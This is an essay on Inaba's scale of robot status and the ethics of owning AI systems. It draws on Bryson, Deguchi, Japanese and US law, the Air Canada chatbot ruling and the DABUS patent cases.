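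The second body costs money and earns nothing. Suppose it adds 2 million yen to the cost of the hypothetical robot, which takes 10 million to build and earns 2.5 million a year. At 5% interest, recovering the cost would take about 5.6 years instead of 4.6. A mill owner who only wants cloth would rather buy a machine that doesn't need company after work, which supports Inaba's forecast.

### Sheepdogs are the harder case

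Inaba gives two verdicts on animal-level robots. Early in the paper, he says they raise no great difficulty, because owners can follow the rules they already follow for livestock and pets. By the end, he thinks their treatment may be a harder ethical problem than the treatment of robots that are persons. The second verdict is better, because people disagree deeply about how to treat livestock and would have the same disagreement about robots under those rules.

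The difficulty comes from the division between persons and things. In Inaba's account, older societies ranked people by status, but they also counted gods, farm animals and crops among the beings that people lived with. Modern society gave all humans equal status and classed everything else as things, whether alive or not. It then divided things into owned and unowned, and stopped treating any of them as objects of moral concern. Environmental ethics and animal law developed where this scheme was failing, and Inaba expects it to fail for autonomous robots too.

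David Gunkel wants to replace the scheme altogether. Shimizu connects Gunkel's book *Person, Thing, Robot*, the last of a trilogy, with the "relational turn", the view that a being's moral standing depends more on how others relate to it than on what it is like inside. Inaba is less radical. He keeps the rule that nobody may own a person, and admits only that "thing" poorly describes a sheepdog or a sheepdog-like robot.

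A sheepdog can't claim rights or be held to duties, so Inaba's ethics of care and training depends on how the handler behaves. His word for training, *chōkyō*, is the word Japanese speakers use for breaking in horses. A good handler is patient, knows what the dog can manage and takes the blame when the flock gets onto the road. Likewise, if an animal-level robot at the mill kept tangling the thread, a good manager would ask who had trained it and whether the job was too hard for it.

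An ethics of this kind can apply even if the robot feels nothing. Kant held that people have no direct duties to animals, but he still condemned cruelty to them because it makes people harder towards one another. Someone who enjoys beating a robot dog might be damaging his own character in the same way. This argument depends on a psychological claim that might be false, and it gives little reason to object to mistreatment that happens inside a computer with nobody watching.

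A more serious problem is that care depends on the owner's circumstances. A shepherd lives with one or two dogs and needs them in good health. Farmers who raise chickens for meat compete on price, and have given their animals a far worse life. A company with 100,000 identical robots is more like the chicken farmer. If such robots could suffer, their owners' good character would not protect them, and they would need minimum legal standards. Inaba could easily accept this, because animal welfare laws already restrict owners without giving animals rights in his strict sense.

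### Status and capital

Inaba returns to the division between persons and things in his 2019 book on labour. He treats the fear that AI will take people's jobs as an old question about machines that has returned, and asks whether AI will affect work differently from earlier mechanisation. A later chapter, "So What Is the Problem?", covers the breakdown of the person–thing division, then virtue, social rank and what he calls "AI and the status system".

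The 2014 paper suggests that these subjects belong together because the older societies that lived closely with animals also ranked human beings. Virtue ethicists have often accepted such ranks, and Aristotle, the tradition's most famous source, defended slavery. A society that learned to speak of good masters and well-trained machines might find it easier to speak of some humans that way. Inaba's proposal for animal-level robots therefore carries a risk for people, even if it is the best available for the robots.

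The book's epilogue discusses AI and capitalism, ending with the relation between AI and capital. His forecast greatly affects who receives the income from robots' work. A robot that is a person eventually keeps its own wages, whereas the mill keeps everything an animal-level robot earns for as long as the robot runs. Human weavers face much the same competition in both cases, but in a world of animal-level robots, a weaver who has lost a job and owns no robots gets none of the income from their work.

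### From cattle to software

In June 2023, Inaba published the essay "Do Androids Dream of Hydroponic Farms?" in *所有とは何か* (*Shoyū to wa nani ka*, "What Is Ownership?"), a volume edited by Masahiko Kishi and Kai Kajitani. The title plays on Philip K. Dick's novel *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?*, in which people keep robot animals. That November, Asa Ito, a scholar of aesthetics, summarised the essay's history of ownership in *AI時代の自律と依存* ("Autonomy and Dependence in the Age of AI"), her slides for a meeting of the Science Council of Japan.

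Inaba assigns each period of this history a typical kind of property. In the early modern period it was livestock and crops, which Inaba counts as living artefacts because people had bred them. After the Industrial Revolution it was dead artefacts such as the loom, and with information technology it became knowledge. AI adds another kind, artefacts that are not biologically alive but move about by themselves and behave in ways humans don't understand.

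For much of history, people owned living things that ate, fell ill and wandered off. The loom is an unusual piece of property by comparison. The English words "cattle", "chattel" and "capital" come from the same Latin root. Inaba's history weakens the assumption that owning something means controlling it. But it doesn't show that owning an AI system is acceptable, because the same history includes the ownership of slaves.

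Ito compares AI to farmed animals and plants. Farmers feed and breed them, but plants also form networks through fungi in the soil, and animals sicken and die at times nobody chose. She concludes that AI is something people "keep" and "tame", and that the usual alternatives, using it as a tool or forming a society with it, both miss this. Her example is LOVOT, a Japanese companion robot that has a body temperature of 37 to 39°C and babbles like a baby. It returns to its charger when its battery runs low, even if its owner still wants to play. LOVOT is close to what Inaba had in mind in 2014, although it is a pet and does no work.

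The law on animals has a useful rule for such machines. Under Article 718 of Japan's Civil Code, an animal's keeper must pay for the harm it does unless the keeper took reasonable care, given the kind of animal. A court could apply the same rule to a robot's keeper without deciding whether the robot meant any harm.

But a cow usually has one keeper, whereas one company trains an AI system and many customers give it instructions. A fault in the system can also appear in every copy on the same day. Ito also gives a reason to doubt that humans make good keepers. She describes a fatal crash in 2018 in which a Tesla driver had fallen asleep while using driver assistance. A court convicted the driver in 2020 for failing to watch the road. Yet experiments have found that people become less attentive when they share a task with a machine, and may lose the sense that they are the ones acting. As the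 machine improves, its keeper may become less able to supervise it as the law expects.

### Should people own robots or befriend them?

Joanna Bryson opposes building robots that are moral subjects, because people would own them. In her 2010 chapter *Robots Should Be Slaves*, she argues that people should think of robots as servants, because treating them as companions leads people to give machines the care they owe one another, and to blame a machine for what its maker or owner did. Bryson has also suggested backing up robots' minds, so that nobody would run into a burning house to save a robot.

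Bryson and Inaba agree that nobody should own a person. But Bryson wants people to build only robots whose owners have no special obligations to them, while Inaba expects most robots to be like sheepdogs, with a welfare that their owners must respect. Bryson's rule is simpler, and it would be enough if builders could always tell when they had made something that can be harmed. If they can't, some will break the rule by accident, and the owners of those robots will need something like Inaba's ethics of care.

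The philosopher Yasuo Deguchi rejects the picture of humans and AI as master and servant. Introducing his book on AI, Kyoto University describes this "master/slave model" as a debate about whether AI will dominate humans or become their slave, and says Deguchi asks instead how people could become AI's best friends. His slides for a Japanese government ministry, *人とAIのあるべき関係* ("The Proper Relationship between Humans and AI"), propose a "fellowship model". He calls AI an "Oops-it's-here technology" because it arrived before anyone had worked out its effects on values and law. He also fears "human unemployment", meaning that people might lose their sense of being irreplaceable once they are no longer the most intelligent beings on Earth.

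Deguchi bases fellowship on what he calls the "WE-turn". He argues that nobody acts alone, since even riding a bicycle depends on the bicycle, the road and the people who made them. In his view, the one who acts is a "we" that can include machines. This idea fits a system that knows more than its user more naturally than the comparison with a shepherd and dog does, because a shepherd normally knows more than the dog. But belonging to the same "we" does not determine who pays for the machine or who compensates a person it harms. It also does not rule out selling AI systems, since a bicycle belongs to the "we" too and its rider may still sell it. Deguchi would need a further reason to rule that out. Inaba's reason is personhood, which applies only if AI systems are persons.

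### An AI agent at the mill

In 2026, the mill's owner can subscribe to an AI agent, a program that uses other software to carry out tasks. The agent can answer customers, write code for the looms and order yarn, often without help, and it can discuss its work in fluent Japanese. A company sells it by the month like any other product, even though nobody would compare its skills to a sheepdog's.

Unlike Inaba's sheepdog, the agent represents the mill in a practical sense when it orders yarn. But it can't be held responsible if it orders ten times too much, because it has no money of its own and the owner can't sue it.

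In the labour book, Inaba compares three ways of getting work done for pay, which Japanese law distinguishes as employment, contracting and mandate. An employee works under the mill's direction, and a contractor promises a finished result. Under a mandate, somebody such as a lawyer handles the mill's affairs using their own judgement. The agent can do all three kinds of work, but it isn't a party to any of the contracts. The mill has a contract only with the company that runs the agent.

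Saying that the mill owns the agent is imprecise. Article 85 of Japan's Civil Code defines a "thing" as a tangible object, and in 2015 the Tokyo District Court held for this reason that nobody could own bitcoins in the Code's sense. A company can own the computers an agent runs on, but it controls the model mainly through secrecy, contracts and intellectual property. If the agent were a person, Inaba's argument about slavery would still apply, because complete control over a person is just as objectionable when its legal form is a licence. The mill would be renting a worker from the company, which would be the master.

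### Courts keep AI on the side of things

Legislatures and courts have so far refused to treat AI systems as persons. Idaho passed a law denying them personhood in 2022, and Utah did the same in 2024. Both laws list AI alongside animals and inanimate objects, a grouping that Inaba says is breaking down. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause, but the EU's AI Act places duties on the companies and people who supply and use AI.

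Contract law reached a similar position long before language models. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, allows "electronic agents" to form contracts without human review. Its official commentary calls such a program a tool of the person who uses it, and the contracts it forms normally bind that person.

Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about fares for bereaved travellers. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and awarded the customer about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. The case illustrates Bryson's worry, since holding the chatbot responsible instead would have protected the airline and left the customer with nothing, because the chatbot had no money.

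Courts have also had to decide whether an AI system can be an inventor. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied for patents naming his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor. The UK Supreme Court ruled against him in 2023, and Japan's Intellectual Property High Court did so in January 2025, holding that an inventor must be a natural person. The courts were interpreting patent statutes, so their rulings do not settle what an AI system is owed. They do show that a machine can do work that would make a human the legal inventor without being recognized as one.

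### Does the agent refute Inaba's scale?

Inaba published his scale in 2014, eight years before ChatGPT was released. His 2022 book on capitalism in the age of AI came out six months before ChatGPT, and his ownership essay came out about six months after it. The essay's description of artefacts that humans don't understand fits a language model better than the sheepdog example does.

Inaba's scale has turned out to be a poor prediction. He placed robots on a single line along which ability, social intelligence and responsibility increase together, and he expected most autonomous machines to stop at the level of an animal. But language models learned to converse and do skilled work without a human-shaped body or a childhood among other people. He could answer that they learned from others indirectly, because the text they learned from is a record of human society. He could then keep his claim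 that minds need a society, but he would have to give up his reason for thinking that working machines would rarely get one.

Inaba's two tests for recognising a person also give different results for today's chatbots. Some users already can't help treating a chatbot as somebody, which counts towards personhood on his first test. The same chatbot fails the test of responsibility, at least in law. Responsibility remains the safer test, especially when a company profits from the chatbot's charm.

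His moral rule, that no one may own a being that can answer for what it does, holds up better. It would apply even if such a being were bad at weaving. The scale has no place for a machine that outperforms most humans at skilled work while nobody knows whether it can be harmed or fairly blamed. Adding a level between sheepdog and person would not help much, because ability, responsibility and welfare can vary separately, and each matters for a different reason. The people running the mill could know what the agent can do without knowing whether overworking it would be cruel.

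Responsibility also depends partly on what other people allow. Workers can pay for their mistakes because they earn wages, and can keep a promise next year because nobody will have erased their memory of making it. A company could give its AI agent a fund for paying damages and a lasting record of its commitments, but it has little reason to do so if the agent would then look more like a person whom it may not own. Slaveholders had the same interest in keeping slaves from holding property or testifying in court, and could then cite the result as evidence that slaves were unfit to do either.
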